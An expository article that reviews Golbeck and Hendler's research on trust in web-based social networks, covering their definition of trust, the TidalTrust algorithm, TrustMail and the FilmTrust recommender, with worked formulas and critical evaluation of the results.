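# Jennifer Golbeck and Jim Hendler's research on trust in web-based social networks

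## What Golbeck and Hendler meant by trust

Jennifer Golbeck and Jim Hendler's computer science research on trust in web-based social networks dates mostly from 2003 to 2006. Golbeck was a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, and Hendler was her adviser. They mainly studied how much one person should trust a stranger when only other people connect the two. They used "web-based social network" to mean a website or a set of linked files in which people list whom they know, sometimes with a rating of each relationship. They defined trust narrowly enough for a person to enter it as a number, wrote algorithms to estimate the missing numbers, and used the estimates in an email program, TrustMail, and a film recommendation site, FilmTrust.

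### Signatures, files and friends

Golbeck and Hendler belonged to a Maryland group working on the Semantic Web, the project of publishing data on the web in a form that programs can read and combine. A program that does this needs a way to choose between sources that conflict, so the project's plans always included a "trust layer", as Artz and Gil (2007) recount in *A Survey of Trust in Computer Science and the Semantic Web*. Most researchers treated this layer as a matter of authentication, such as using a digital signature to check that a file came from the person who claims to have written it.

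In 2003 Golbeck, Parsia and Hendler, in *Trust Networks on the Semantic Web*, distinguished knowing who wrote something from believing it. A signature can establish that Chuck wrote a restaurant review, but not that he knows anything about food. The Maryland researchers were interested in trust as credibility or reliability, and proposed estimating it from what a person's friends think. Artz and Gil credit Khare and Rifkin with pointing out in 1997 that cryptography does not by itself provide trust. The 2003 paper added a way for people to record the missing information about credibility.

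Golbeck and colleagues extended FOAF ("Friend of a Friend"), a Semantic Web vocabulary that people use to describe themselves and list whom they know. FOAF identifies each person by an email address, and people link their own files to their friends' files, so a program can start from a few files and follow the links to assemble a large network. Plain FOAF records only that Alice knows Bob. The extension let Alice also rate her trust in Bob from 1 (absolute distrust) to 9 (absolute trust), with 5 as neutral. She could rate him in general or on particular subjects, with a different rating for each. They also proposed a first formula, a weighted average, for estimating ratings that nobody had entered.

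Hendler co-wrote that paper, two more in 2004 (*Accuracy of Metrics for Inferring Trust and Reputation* and *Reputation Network Analysis for Email Filtering*) and two in 2006 (*Inferring binary trust relationships in Web-based social networks* and *FilmTrust*). He also advised Golbeck's 2005 dissertation, *Computing and Applying Trust in Web-based Social Networks*. Golbeck was the sole author of several papers on FilmTrust and on TidalTrust, her algorithm for estimating trust on a numerical scale. These include *Computing with Trust* (2006) and *Generating Predictive Movie Recommendations from Trust in Social Networks*. The definition of trust appears in work she wrote alone, so it is fair to credit it to her, though the wider research programme was joint. In the 2004 papers, Golbeck and Hendler use "reputation" for the rating one person gives another, which they call "trust" elsewhere.

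### A belief and a commitment

*A Definition of Trust for Computing with Social Networks*, an unsigned draft from the Maryland laboratory, gives the fullest version of the definition. The draft is almost certainly a version of Golbeck's *Computing with Trust*, since their abstracts nearly match. It says that Alice trusts Bob when she commits to an action because she believes Bob's future actions will lead to a good outcome.

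Trust in Golbeck's sense requires both belief and commitment. If Alice thinks Bob is a careful driver but would never get into his car, she doesn't trust him in this sense, because she hasn't committed herself to anything. She also doesn't trust him if she gets in expecting the worst, only because she has no other way home, since she lacks the belief.

The two halves come from psychology and sociology. In 1962 the psychologist Morton Deutsch described a person facing an ambiguous path, which may turn out well or badly depending on what somebody else does. Taking the path is a trusting choice. In 1999 the sociologist Piotr Sztompka defined trust as "a bet about the future contingent actions of others." A bet combines an expectation with a stake. Sherchan, Nepal and Paris explain in *A Survey of Trust in Social Networks* (2013) that sociologists count such a bet as trust only if it affects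 what the person making it does.

Golbeck's definition omits Deutsch's condition that the bad result would do more harm than the good result would do good, which Golembiewski and McConkie disputed in 1975. The stakes can therefore be tiny. In the draft's example, Alice trusts Bob about email if she opens his message believing that he will not waste her time. An email program needs this kind of trust, which is weaker than the trust involved in lending Bob money.

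Computer science already had a much richer model of trust, from Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, which set out to formalise trust for artificial agents. Marsh distinguished an agent's basic disposition to trust, its general trust in a particular other agent, and its trust in that agent in a particular situation. The model calculated trust as a value between −1 and 1 from variables such as importance, utility, competence and risk. Golbeck objected that Marsh's agents could record past dealings and observed behaviour, whereas members of a social network enter one rating, with no history or stated context. Most of the model's inputs would therefore be missing. Artz and Gil likewise observe that researchers who cite Marsh often simplify the model or do not follow it, because values for some of the variables are so hard to find. Golbeck also wanted a definition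 that ordinary users could understand, since otherwise nobody could know what their ratings meant.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the definition does not explain why Alice believes what she does about Bob. Her reasons may come from her own dealings with him or from an outside source. Golbeck left this open deliberately, and the rest of the work depends on it, because if an outside source can support the belief, a friend's word can too.

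### What follows from the definition

Transitivity, applied to trust, means that trust can pass along a chain of people. Golbeck says trust is not transitive in the mathematical sense, because if Alice highly trusts Bob and Bob highly trusts Chuck, Alice need not highly trust Chuck. In mathematics, if a is larger than b and b is larger than c, then a must be larger than c, however long the series. Still, people do ask friends about plumbers, and a friend's answer gives them a preliminary opinion of a plumber they have never met. Golbeck expects this kind of trust to weaken with distance. Alice has better reason to trust Chuck if Bob knows him directly than if Bob is passing on what he heard from Denise.

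Composability means that Alice can combine several people's opinions of Chuck into one. For example, Bob might tell her what he heard about Chuck from Denise, and Frank might tell her what he heard from Gen. Golbeck treats each report as evidence for Alice's belief, so more reports give the belief more support. She leaves open how to weigh them, and allows that the method may differ between people and situations.

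People who agree may all be relying on the same evidence. *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, by Jøsang, Marsh (the same Marsh) and Pope, gives the example of Alice, who asks her friends whether tomorrow will be sunny. They all say yes, but they all saw the same forecast, so she has one piece of evidence and thinks she has several. The paper represents an opinion as shares of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. In one example, two people hold opposite opinions, each with an uncertainty of 0.10. Combining the opinions lowers the uncertainty to 0.06 if they rest on separate observations, but leaves it at 0.10 if they rest on the same ones. A bare trust rating doesn't include its source, so an algorithm that has only the ratings cannot tell whether Denise and Gen formed their opinions of Chuck separately or both heard about him from his brother.

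Trust is personal under this definition because people differ on what counts as a "good outcome". If two salespeople bid for the same contract, each wants a different decision from the contract manager. They may therefore trust the manager to different degrees without either being mistaken. Golbeck concludes that there is rarely a single correct value for a person's trustworthiness, and that a calculation should start from the individual who is asking. Researchers call an algorithm that does this a personal metric, while a global metric gives everybody the same answer about the same person. Artz and Gil cite some support for personal metrics in work by Massa and Avesani (2005), which suggests that a global value may be less accurate than a locally calculated one for controversial users, whom some people trust and others distrust.

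Trust can also be asymmetric, meaning that two people may trust each other to different degrees. Employees typically say they trust their supervisors more than the supervisors trust them. The 2003 network already allowed for this because it recorded each person's rating of the other separately.

### Why a scale

The Maryland researchers surveyed more than 125 web-based social networks and found six that let members express trust in some form. On one of them, eCademy, members could only mark a friend as "trusted" or make no statement. That format works for facts such as whether two people have met, but the researchers argue in the draft that it suits trust badly because trust comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no mark cannot distinguish a friend Alice half trusts from one she trusts completely.

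A threshold reconciles numerical trust ratings with a definition based on commitment, which seems to be a yes-or-no matter, since Alice either hires the plumber or does not. The social scientist Diego Gambetta had argued that one person counts another as trusted above a certain level, and that this level varies between people and, for the same person, with circumstances. Golbeck therefore asked users for a value and let them decide where the threshold lay. On this reading, the number measures how strong the belief is, and a person makes the commitment when the belief is strong enough for the occasion. Alice might hire a plumber she rates 6 to fix a tap but want one she rates 9 for the boiler.

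Numbers also suit algorithms better than labels such as "high trust", because a program can average them. The range mattered less, and it changed. A scale with a maximum of 10 replaced the 1–9 scale of 2003. The draft lists the newer scale as 0–10 for FilmTrust and for an earlier Maryland site, the Trust Project. Orkut, a social network of the time, used 0–3. Golbeck's dissertation still includes yes-or-no ratings, with one set of algorithms for them and another for continuous scales.

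### One number for two kinds of trust

When Alice asks Bob about plumbers, she may be relying on him in either of two ways. Bob may know the plumber, or he may know somebody who does, in which case Alice depends on his judgement of advisers. Both the draft and the published 2006 paper acknowledge that Alice may trust Bob in one of these ways but not the other. In the 2006 passage, which Open Measure's *Trust Transitivity (Dictionary Entry)* reproduces, Alice may trust Bob about films but not trust him at all to pick out other people whose opinions about films are worth having. Golbeck nevertheless wants a single rating to cover both kinds of trust, and argues that the definition supports this.

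1. To trust Bob is to act on a belief that his actions will lead to a good outcome.
2. Answering Alice's question about Chuck is one of Bob's actions, and the good outcome is that Alice gets a good plumber.
3. So if Alice trusts Bob, she can act on his answer when he knows Chuck himself.
4. If Bob does not know Chuck, he may decide that the best way to help Alice is to ask Denise, whom he trusts to give him good information.
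5. Since Alice trusts Bob to come back with good information, she can expect the steps he takes to get it to be trustworthy as well.
6. So Alice's one rating of Bob covers both his own opinion of Chuck and his choice of Denise as an adviser.

The problem is in the fifth step. Suppose Bob has had three bathrooms rebuilt and knows which local plumbers do good work, but believes anybody who sounds confident. Alice, who knows this, would rate his opinion of a plumber he has hired at 9 out of 10 and his choice of advisers at 2. Golbeck's system lets her enter only one number. If she enters 9, a recommendation that reaches her through Bob's confident friend Denise will count for far too much. If she enters 2, she loses his good advice about plumbers he has hired. A 5 would be too low for his opinion of those plumbers and too high for his choice of advisers. The definition shows that both attitudes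 are trust, but not that they are equally strong, because it allows Alice to believe that one of Bob's actions will turn out well and another badly.

Golbeck's other, better reason is practical. Social networks rarely, if ever, ask their members for such fine distinctions, and a single rating fits the way people already use them. One could add that many people don't know how well their friends choose advisers, so a second rating might be mostly guesswork. On this view, the single rating is a simplification, which is acceptable if the resulting estimates are accurate enough.

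The story about Bob also differs from the calculation it is meant to justify. In the story, Bob thinks about Alice's problem and picks Denise because she knows about plumbers. The program instead uses the rating he gave Denise earlier, perhaps for reasons unrelated to plumbing, and continues along the chain without any action from him. Nothing in the calculation corresponds to Alice's confidence that Bob would choose carefully whom to ask.

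Security researchers had raised a similar worry years before. In *Why isn't trust transitive?* (1997), Christianson and Harbison describe a situation in which B can in effect add to A's trust assumptions without A's agreement. They were writing about cryptography between organisations that share data, where a mistaken assumption may expose a company's records. Golbeck's claim is weaker than the one they attack, since she never holds that trust passes along intact, and Alice can ignore an estimate on a screen. But the worry does apply to long chains, where Denise influences Alice's estimate of Chuck although Alice has never heard of Denise.

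Artz and Gil criticize Golbeck and Hendler's work, along with several other methods for networks of trust ratings, for ignoring context and so failing to separate trust on a topic from trust in referrals. The criticism is a little harsh about topics, because the 2003 vocabulary let Alice rate Bob on particular subjects, but it is correct about referrals, because a rating of Bob on plumbing still has to cover both his knowledge of plumbers and his choice of people to ask. Other researchers separated the two. Artz and Gil point to a 2004 method by Ding and colleagues that treats expertise in a field and skill at recommending experts as separate quantities. Sherchan and colleagues describe a peer-to-peer design by Singh and others in which each program keeps two scores for every other program it deals with, one for the service it provides and one for its referrals, and updates them after each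 interaction. Such a design needs a record of past dealings, which Marsh's agents had but the members of Golbeck's networks, who only entered ratings, did not supply.

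## How trust in a stranger is calculated

Members of the Maryland networks supplied only ratings, so the algorithms work from who rated whom and how highly. The source is the person deciding whether to trust someone, and the sink is the person they are deciding about. If the source has rated the sink, that rating is direct trust. If not, an algorithm called a trust metric calculates inferred trust from the ratings that link the two. Between 2003 and 2006, Golbeck and her co-authors published three main kinds of trust metric.

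### A weighted average with a cap

The 2003 method uses the source's own rating of the sink if there is one. Otherwise the program checks the ratings given by the source's neighbours, the people the source has rated. If a neighbour hasn't rated the sink, the program repeats the procedure from that neighbour until it reaches people who have. It then works back towards the source, averaging the results at each step and giving more weight to neighbours with higher ratings.

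Golbeck and colleagues also wanted to stop the source from trusting somebody at the far end of a chain more than the people in between. They therefore capped each neighbour's answer at the source's rating of that neighbour. Writing t(i,j) for i's trust in j, the inferred trust of source i in sink s is:

t(i,s) = Σ t(i,j) × min[t(i,j), t(j,s)] ÷ Σ t(i,j)

The sums cover every neighbour j from whom a chain leads to s, and "min" takes the smaller of two numbers. Suppose Alice rates Bob 6 and Denise 8 on the 2003 scale of 1 to 9, while Bob rates Chuck 9 and Denise rates Chuck 5. Because Alice rates Bob 6, his 9 counts as a 6, and her inferred trust in Chuck is (6×6 + 8×5) ÷ 14, or 5.4. Without the cap it would be 6.7. The cap applies to each neighbour's rating separately, so the average can exceed Alice's trust in her least trusted neighbour. If Bob and Denise both rated Chuck 9, the result would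 be 7.1, which is higher than Alice's rating of Bob.

The cap gives odd results at the bottom of the scale, where 1 means absolute distrust and 5 is neutral. Suppose Alice rates Bob 2, and Bob, her only link to Chuck, rates Chuck 9. The formula gives Chuck a 2, so Alice distrusts him because someone she distrusts thinks well of him. Alice may have reason to ignore Bob's praise, but it isn't evidence against Chuck, so a neutral 5 would make more sense. Golbeck and colleagues called the formula simple and expected to need more complex metrics.

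### Counting votes

Some networks let members say only whether they trust somebody. For these, Golbeck and Hendler developed a method that amounts to a majority vote among the people the source trusts. It counts trust as 1 and its absence as 0, averages their answers, and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.

A vote might work because a majority can be right more often than any single adviser. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of five 83.7%. Accuracy can increase further along a chain. If each of the three advisers takes the majority answer from three other people who are right 70% of the time, the final majority is right 88% of the time.

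The same arithmetic reduces accuracy when advisers are wrong more often than right. At 40% accuracy, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, and a second round of polling lowers that to 28.4%. So the method depends on the source's trusted neighbours being right more than half the time and not all making the same mistake. In her dissertation, Golbeck analysed the yes-or-no algorithms mathematically and on simulated and real networks, and concluded that they should be quite accurate. But rounding discards the margin of the vote, so a bare majority and a unanimous vote produce the same "yes".

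### TidalTrust

Golbeck designed TidalTrust for numerical scales after measuring how ratings behaved in the Trust Project network, which had about 2,000 people and just over 2,500 connections, with ratings from 1 to 10. When a source and one of the source's neighbours had both rated the same third person, she recorded the difference between their ratings. The average difference fell almost linearly as the source's trust in the neighbour rose, with a correlation of −0.991.

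That figure is less impressive than it looks. Golbeck had too few cases with ratings of 1 to 5, so she used only 6 to 10, and the line appears to run through just five averages. Averages can fit a line closely even when individual pairs of people disagree a good deal. The figure is decent evidence that trusted neighbours agree with the source more, but only in the upper half of the scale.

She then compared the source's rating of a person with the last rating in a longer chain leading to the same person. The table gives the lowest average gap she found for each kind of chain, in points on the 10-point scale.

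| Lowest trust rating on the chain | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.52 | 1.92 | 2.44 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.70 | 2.05 | 2.52 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 2.08 | 2.37 | 2.92 |

Both length and trust matter. Going from two links to three costs about as much accuracy as dropping from a 10 to a 7, since two-link chains with a 7 had a gap of 1.50. TidalTrust therefore looks for the shortest chains first, and then for the strongest among them:

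1. The program searches outward from the source one link at a time, which computer scientists call a breadth-first search. When it first reaches somebody who has rated the sink, it finishes checking chains of that length and ignores longer ones.
2. It finds the path strength of each chain, which is the lowest rating on the way from the source to the last adviser. The adviser's rating of the sink does not count here, or the program would throw out bad reports about the sink as though they came from bad advisers.
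3. The strength of the strongest chain becomes the threshold.
4. The program works back from the sink. At each step it averages the answers of neighbours rated at or above the threshold, using the ratings as weights.

The formula for the last step is the 2003 average with a threshold in place of the cap:

t(i,s) = Σ t(i,j) × t(j,s) ÷ Σ t(i,j), for neighbours j with t(i,j) ≥ threshold

The name refers to how the calculation sweeps out to the sink and then back. Golbeck considered two simpler rules for choosing advisers. In the first, each person on the chain would consult only the neighbours they trusted most, but one person's highest rating might be 10 and another's 6. In the second, everyone would use the highest rating the source had given anyone as the minimum, but this would often leave no chain. Golbeck instead chose the highest minimum that still leaves a chain.

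In one example, the source, S, rates A 8 and E 5. A rates B 9 and C 8, and E rates F 9. Only B, C and F have rated the sink, at 10, 5 and 2 respectively. All three chains have the same length. The chains through B and C each have a strength of 8, while the chain through F has a strength of 5 because of S's low rating of E. The threshold is therefore 8, and the chain through F is excluded. A's estimate is (9×10 + 8×5) ÷ (9 + 8), which is 130/17, or 7.65. S uses only A's estimate, so the final result is also 7.65.

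Without the threshold, F's low rating of the sink would count, and the answer would be 5.48, close to the plain average of the three ratings, 5.67. The 2003 formula would give 5.15. The weights change the result much less than the threshold does. A plain average of B's and C's ratings is 7.5, and weighting raises it only to 7.65. This is typical, because the threshold leaves only neighbours with fairly similar ratings.

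The method works poorly when there is only one chain. Suppose S rates A 2, and A rates the sink 10. The strongest chain has a strength of 2, so the threshold is 2 and A passes. The estimate is (2×10) ÷ 2, which is 10. S's rating of A cancels out, so S ends up with A's complete trust in the sink despite hardly trusting A. The 2003 cap would give 2. Neither answer is good, because A's rating gives S very little information, and "don't know" would be a more accurate result.

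A similar problem is that TidalTrust doesn't lower an estimate when the chain is long, although Golbeck expected trust to weaken along a chain. It gives priority to short chains, but if the only chain has five links and the last adviser rates the stranger 10, the estimate is still 10. Golbeck advised anyone using the algorithm to adjust the maximum search depth and the threshold to suit the network. A fixed minimum threshold of, say, 6 would remove the single-chain case but leave more sources without an estimate.

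### Testing the estimates

Nobody can check an estimate of trust between two strangers, because there is no real rating to compare it with. So researchers usually test an algorithm on pairs in which one person has already rated the other. They hide that rating and use the algorithm to estimate it from the rest of the network. The error is the difference between the estimate and the hidden rating.

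On the 10-point scale, TidalTrust's average error was 1.09 in the Trust Project network and 1.35 in the FilmTrust network, which then had about 500 members. Golbeck compared it with the simple average of all ratings of the person being rated, which had errors of 1.43 and 1.93. TidalTrust's errors were 24% and 30% smaller, and both differences were statistically significant. She did not include other trust algorithms because none produced values on the scale that members used.

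These results are respectable, but the test can use only pairs in which the source has already rated the sink, and such people probably have more friends in common than two strangers do. The error could well be larger for real strangers, whom the algorithm is meant to assess. Golbeck also warned that the importance of chain length and trust would vary between networks, and did not present TidalTrust as the best algorithm for all of them.

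### One answer for everybody

The simple average is a global metric, since everyone who asks about the sink gets the same answer. EigenTrust and Advogato were among the more sophisticated global metrics. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks. It adapts PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the links it receives from other highly ranked pages, so the opinion of a highly trusted computer counts for more. Raph Levien's Advogato starts from a few designated authorities and uses members' certifications of one another to decide who belongs to a trusted group.

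Golbeck argued that a global trust score is better suited to computers than to people. A computer that sends corrupted files will probably send them to everyone, so its users should agree about it, but people often disagree about whom to trust. She considered Advogato closer to her own approach because it calculates trust from a particular starting point. Advogato always starts from the same authorities, while TidalTrust can start from any member.

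The test results give the personal approach some support, since TidalTrust had smaller errors than the simple average in both networks. But the simple average is a very crude global metric, and the comparison did not include EigenTrust or Advogato. Global metrics also have practical advantages, since a program can calculate one score per person, reuse it, and score anyone who has been rated at least once. A personal metric requires a new calculation for each source and gives no answer when no chain connects the source to the sink.

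### TrustMail

TrustMail was an email program that showed a trust rating beside each message and let users sort their inbox by it. The recipient was the source and the sender was the sink. Golbeck and colleagues gave the example of a graduate student who writes to a professor at a distant university. The professor has never heard of the student, but one of the professor's colleagues has corresponded with the student, found the comments insightful and rated the student highly. TrustMail uses that rating to put a high score beside the message, so the professor knows it is worth opening.

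A spam filter removes messages that nobody wants, but it doesn't help the professor choose among fifty legitimate ones from strangers. A list of approved senders doesn't help either, because the student is not on it. Low ratings can also help by moving messages from people who often send irrelevant email further down the inbox.

TrustMail can score a message only if a chain connects the recipient to the sender. To estimate how often such a chain might exist, Golbeck used the mail folders of 150 employees of Enron, the energy company whose email became public during a federal investigation. She counted one person as connected to another if the first had sent the second at least two emails. Recipients had direct connections to 37% of senders and could reach another 55% through other people, so TrustMail could have scored 92% of senders if the connections had included trust ratings.

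The Enron emails carried no trust ratings, so the study measured how many messages could have had a score, not whether the scores would have been accurate or helpful. Enron's staff also worked for one company and wrote to each other constantly. Golbeck thought other groups might reach similar figures if their email programs made it easy to rate people, but this assumes people would bother. In *Robust Estimation of Message Importance using Inferred Inter-Recipient Trust* (2010), Tsugawa, Takahashi and colleagues took TrustMail as a starting point for their work on helping people sort unread email.

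### Trust without confidence

A single number cannot show both how much the source should trust the sink and how sure the source should be of that estimate. TidalTrust would give the professor the same 7 whether twenty close friends had all rated the sink 7 or one distant acquaintance had. The single-chain problem is an extreme version of this, since a 10 from somebody the source hardly trusts looks the same as a 10 from a best friend.

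Golbeck later worked on this problem with Ugur Kuter. Their algorithm, SUNNY, uses repeated random sampling to estimate how much confidence to place in each source of information, then calculates trust using only the high-confidence sources. It was more accurate than TidalTrust in their experiments. This suggests that the short chains and high trust ratings TidalTrust relies on are not always enough to identify a good adviser.

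### Distrust

TidalTrust also makes poor use of distrust. On a scale from 1 to 10, a low rating may mean that Alice thinks Bob is dishonest or only that she has little reason to rely on him. A low rating from an adviser who has rated the stranger directly lowers the estimate. But when Alice gives a possible adviser a low rating, the program normally ignores that adviser and infers nothing about the people the adviser likes or dislikes.

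DuBois, Golbeck and Srinivasan point out in *Predicting Trust and Distrust in Social Networks* (2011) that distrust does not pass along a chain as trust does. If Alice distrusts Bob and Bob distrusts Chuck, it is hard to say whether Alice should trust Chuck. He may be her natural ally or someone even worse than Bob. *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust*, which extends PageRank to handle distrust, describes the difficulty as finding a model that is both logically consistent and psychologically plausible.

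In 2004, Guha and colleagues made one of the first attempts to calculate trust between strangers, using data from Epinions, a product review site where members could mark each other as trusted or not. As DuBois and colleagues describe it, the method repeatedly combines several kinds of inference. One follows chains of trust, another links people who trust the same people, and a third works backwards along a rating. Guha and colleagues tried letting distrust spread for only one step and at every step. Their best result was correctly predicting 85% of the time whether a hidden rating was positive or negative, in a test with equal numbers of each.

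DuBois and colleagues combined two measurements. For the first, they used only the positive ratings, assumed that each link worked with a fixed probability, and calculated the chance that at least one chain of working links connected two people. Unlike a TidalTrust estimate, this chance falls as chains get longer and rises with the number of chains. For the second, they treated the network as a physical system in which trust pulls people together like a spring and distrust pushes them apart. If two of Alice's friends disagree about Chuck, he is partly pulled towards her and partly pushed away. Once the system settles, the distance between two people indicates whether they are likely to trust each other.

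The researchers hid 500 or 1,000 ratings at a time in data from Epinions, Slashdot (a technology site) and Wikipedia's administrator elections. The method classified 89%, 82% and 81% of them correctly. Most of the ratings were positive, so a program that always guessed "trust" would have scored about 85%, 77% and 78%, while missing every case of distrust. The new method found between 78% and 89% of the hidden negative ratings.

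The algorithm's predictions of distrust were right only 51% to 61% of the time, compared with at least 93% for its predictions of trust. Because there were far more positive ratings than negative ones, mistakes about even a small share of trusted people produced many false alarms. An email program could reasonably use a prediction of distrust to move a message down the list, but not to delete it.

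Unlike Golbeck's earlier algorithms, the spring model cannot represent asymmetric trust, because the distance from Alice to Bob is the same as the distance from Bob to Alice. DuBois and colleagues found no simple way to change this and left it as an open problem.

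## FilmTrust: recommending films through trusted people

Golbeck and Hendler's site FilmTrust used estimates of trust to help members decide whether to watch a film. It predicted how much a member would like a film they had looked up, whereas most recommendation sites suggest things a person might like.

### What members did and saw

Members rated films from half a star to four stars and could write reviews. They could also list other members as friends, but had to give each friend a trust rating. The instructions were to base this rating on how likely they would be to want to see a film the friend had rented. Members could see who had listed them as a friend, but not the trust ratings they had received. Golbeck kept these ratings private because people might not rate a friend honestly if the friend could see the result.

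Each film's page showed the average of all members' ratings and a "recommended rating", which used only ratings from people whom the member viewing the page trusted, directly or through others. The page also sorted reviews by how much the member trusted each reviewer, most trusted first. Golbeck designed the recommended rating for cases like *A Clockwork Orange*, which had an average of 3 stars. Many members gave it 4, but a sizeable group hated it. One member had given it half a star, and the recommended rating for that member was also half a star.

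### Choosing whose ratings count

The program calculated a recommended rating in four steps:

1. It looked for people the member had rated directly who had also rated the film. If there were none, it searched outward as TidalTrust does and used only the nearest raters it found.
2. It found the member's trust in each of these raters, using TidalTrust where there was no direct rating.
3. It kept only the raters with the highest trust value.
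4. It averaged their ratings of the film, using trust as the weight, and rounded the result to the nearest half star.

Writing t(s,i) for member s's trust in rater i, and r(i,m) for that rater's rating of film m, the recommended rating is:

r(s,m) = Σ t(s,i) × r(i,m) ÷ Σ t(s,i)

In *Semantic Web Interaction through Trust Network Recommender Systems*, Golbeck gives an example in which Alice rates her trust in Bob as 9 and in Chuck as 3. Bob gives *Jaws* 4 stars and Chuck gives it 2. The recommended rating for Alice is (9×4 + 3×2) ÷ (9 + 3), or 3.5 stars.

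This doesn't match the third step. Bob's 9 is the highest trust value, so the program should drop Chuck and give Alice a 4. Under that step, the weights never make any difference, because all the remaining raters have the same trust value. The paper does not explain the mismatch. The example may only be there to illustrate the formula, or the site may have used a looser rule. In *Trust and Recommendations*, Victor, De Cock and Cornelis describe the method as using every rater whose trust value is above some threshold, which would give 3.5 if the threshold were low enough to include Chuck. The half-star difference is small, but it matters to anyone trying to rebuild the method.

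Under either rule, a recommended rating can depend on very few people. If Bob is Alice's only friend who has rated *Jaws*, his rating becomes her recommendation, even if three hundred other members have rated it. This helps Alice if Bob shares her taste. But his rating also reflects his own quirks, which would mostly cancel out in an average of three hundred ratings.

### The experiment

Golbeck tested the predictions when FilmTrust had just over 500 members, who had entered about 11,250 ratings and reviews of 1,250 films. About 150 members had no social connections, so the test used the other 350 or so, and covered 1,152 films. It compared each member's actual rating of a film with the recommended rating, the average rating and a prediction from collaborative filtering, which uses the ratings of people who have rated other items similarly. The test measured similarity by the correlation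 between two members' ratings.

Overall, neither the recommended ratings nor collaborative filtering was significantly more accurate than the average rating. Golbeck attributed this to members mostly agreeing with the average. The site had asked new members to rate any films they had seen from the top 50 of the American Film Institute's list of 100 films, and these received unusually high ratings. In a random sample of films, about half of all ratings were within half a star of the average, so a personal prediction had little room to improve on it.

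Golbeck then looked only at ratings that differed from the average by at least half a star, then at least one star, and so on. Each step raised the average's error by about half a star, as one would expect, but raised the recommended rating's error by less than 0.1. The recommended rating was significantly more accurate than the average from half a star up, and than collaborative filtering from one star up. Both results had p < 0.01, meaning that a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the methods were equally accurate. Collaborative filtering stayed close to the average throughout.

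According to the paper, about 75% of ratings differed from the average by more than half a star. This seems to conflict with the earlier statement that half of all ratings were within half a star of it. The two figures would be consistent if Golbeck had rounded the averages to the nearest half star, because gaps of exactly half a star would then be common and could fall into both groups.

For members with at least one connection, the site could calculate a recommended rating for 95% of the possible pairs of member and film.

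### Who benefits?

The paper concludes that trust-based predictions are significantly more accurate than the simple average. This is too strong, since the two methods tied overall. The abstract of Golbeck's dissertation more carefully claims an advantage only where the member's opinion diverges from the average.

If the recommended rating tied overall but did better on 75% of the ratings, it must have done worse on the other 25%. For example, if it was 0.2 stars closer on 75% of the ratings, an exact tie would require it to be 0.6 stars further off on the rest. The tie was only a lack of statistically significant difference, so the real loss may have been smaller. This contradicts the paper's statement that the recommended rating also aligns with the average for members who agree with the average, because the recommended rating would then have done better overall.

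Selecting cases in which the average did badly also favours other methods. Suppose a film averages 3 stars. The scale stops at 4, so anybody who disagrees by more than one star must have given it a lower rating. A program that subtracted one star from the average would do better in all of these cases, without using any information about people's tastes. But that program's error would still grow by half a star at each step of Golbeck's test, and the recommended rating's error grew far more slowly. So the trusted members' ratings probably contained information about unusual tastes.

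Alice doesn't know before seeing a film whether she will disagree with its average rating. She can see only that the recommended rating and the average differ. When the two are the same, their errors are the same too, so an overall tie implies that neither was clearly better on the films where they differed. The experiment therefore gives Alice no general reason to prefer the recommended rating. She might still prefer it if she has often disagreed with the average before, or if the film is one that people tend to love or hate. The paper doesn't report separate results for such members or films.

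The membership was also unusual. People joined through a friend's invitation or a post in a film forum, and many came from Semantic Web circles. They may have rated their friends more carefully than most people would. Golbeck warned that inaccurate trust ratings would ruin the predictions, and that nobody yet knew how the method would work on networks with millions of members. She also acknowledged using a basic form of collaborative filtering, and suggested that combining it with trust might work as well or better.

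A later analysis of FilmTrust was less favourable. *Improving Recommendation Accuracy by Clustering Social Networks with Trust* (DuBois, Golbeck and colleagues, 2009) used 8,457 ratings from 348 well-connected members. The average error was 0.535 stars for collaborative filtering and 0.635 stars, about 19% higher, for a trust-based method. The researchers calculated trust from the probability that a chain connects two people, so they did not test TidalTrust. Collaborative filtering compared only people with at least four films in common, which may have excluded some hard cases. Still, the results do not support the idea that trust predicts film ratings better in general.

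The 2009 study mainly tested whether giving 5% more weight to people in the same trust-based group would improve collaborative filtering. At best, this reduced the error from 0.53460 to 0.53452. The improvement was statistically significant but too small for anyone choosing a film to notice.

### Agreement about favourites

Golbeck suspected that people base trust on strong opinions. Suppose Alice and Bob both hated the *Lord of the Rings* films and loved *From Justin to Kelly*, but disagree about many films they don't feel strongly about. They might trust each other more than someone who agreed with them more often but disagreed about these films. A correlation over all their ratings could miss this. DuBois and colleagues cite later work by Golbeck which found that trust reflects agreement on extreme ratings. This would help explain why trust worked best for unusual opinions, and suggests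 collaborative filtering could improve by giving such agreement more weight, even on sites with no trust ratings.

There is much less evidence for sorting reviews by trust. In a pilot study, nine people ranked reviews of a film by how closely each matched their own opinion. Their rankings were often the same as the trust-based order, and usually close to it when they differed. All nine reacted very positively to the trust-based order. Golbeck treated these results as preliminary. The paper mentions no comparison with another order, such as newest first, so it is hard to know how much of their enthusiasm was due to trust.

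### Tests on other sites

Victor and colleagues compared several trust-based methods on Epinions, a product review site, and paid special attention to controversial items, which had both strong supporters and strong opponents. A site could identify these items before Alice rates them, because it can already see that opinions are split, whereas Golbeck's selection of ratings far from the average depends on knowing Alice's own rating.

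They used two sets of data, one with ratings of how helpful members found reviews and the other with ratings of products, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average error, with coverage (the share of cases in which the method could make a prediction) in brackets.

| Method | Controversial reviews | Random reviews | Controversial products | Random products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the item | 1.25 (100%) | 0.18 (100%) | 1.35 (100%) | 0.82 (100%) |
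| Collaborative filtering | 0.96 (94%) | 0.19 (98%) | 1.34 (81%) | 0.84 (79%) |
| FilmTrust's formula, direct trust only | 0.86 (63%) | 0.13 (89%) | 1.33 (41%) | 0.87 (34%) |
| FilmTrust's formula, chains of up to two links | 0.91 (88%) | 0.15 (97%) | 1.37 (76%) | 0.90 (72%) |

Trust helped a good deal with controversial reviews, but made almost no difference with controversial products. On random products it did worse than the simple average. Some of its advantage may come from lower coverage, since a method that makes no prediction in hard cases avoids the errors it would have made there. Allowing longer chains raised coverage on controversial reviews from 63% to 88%, but also raised the error.

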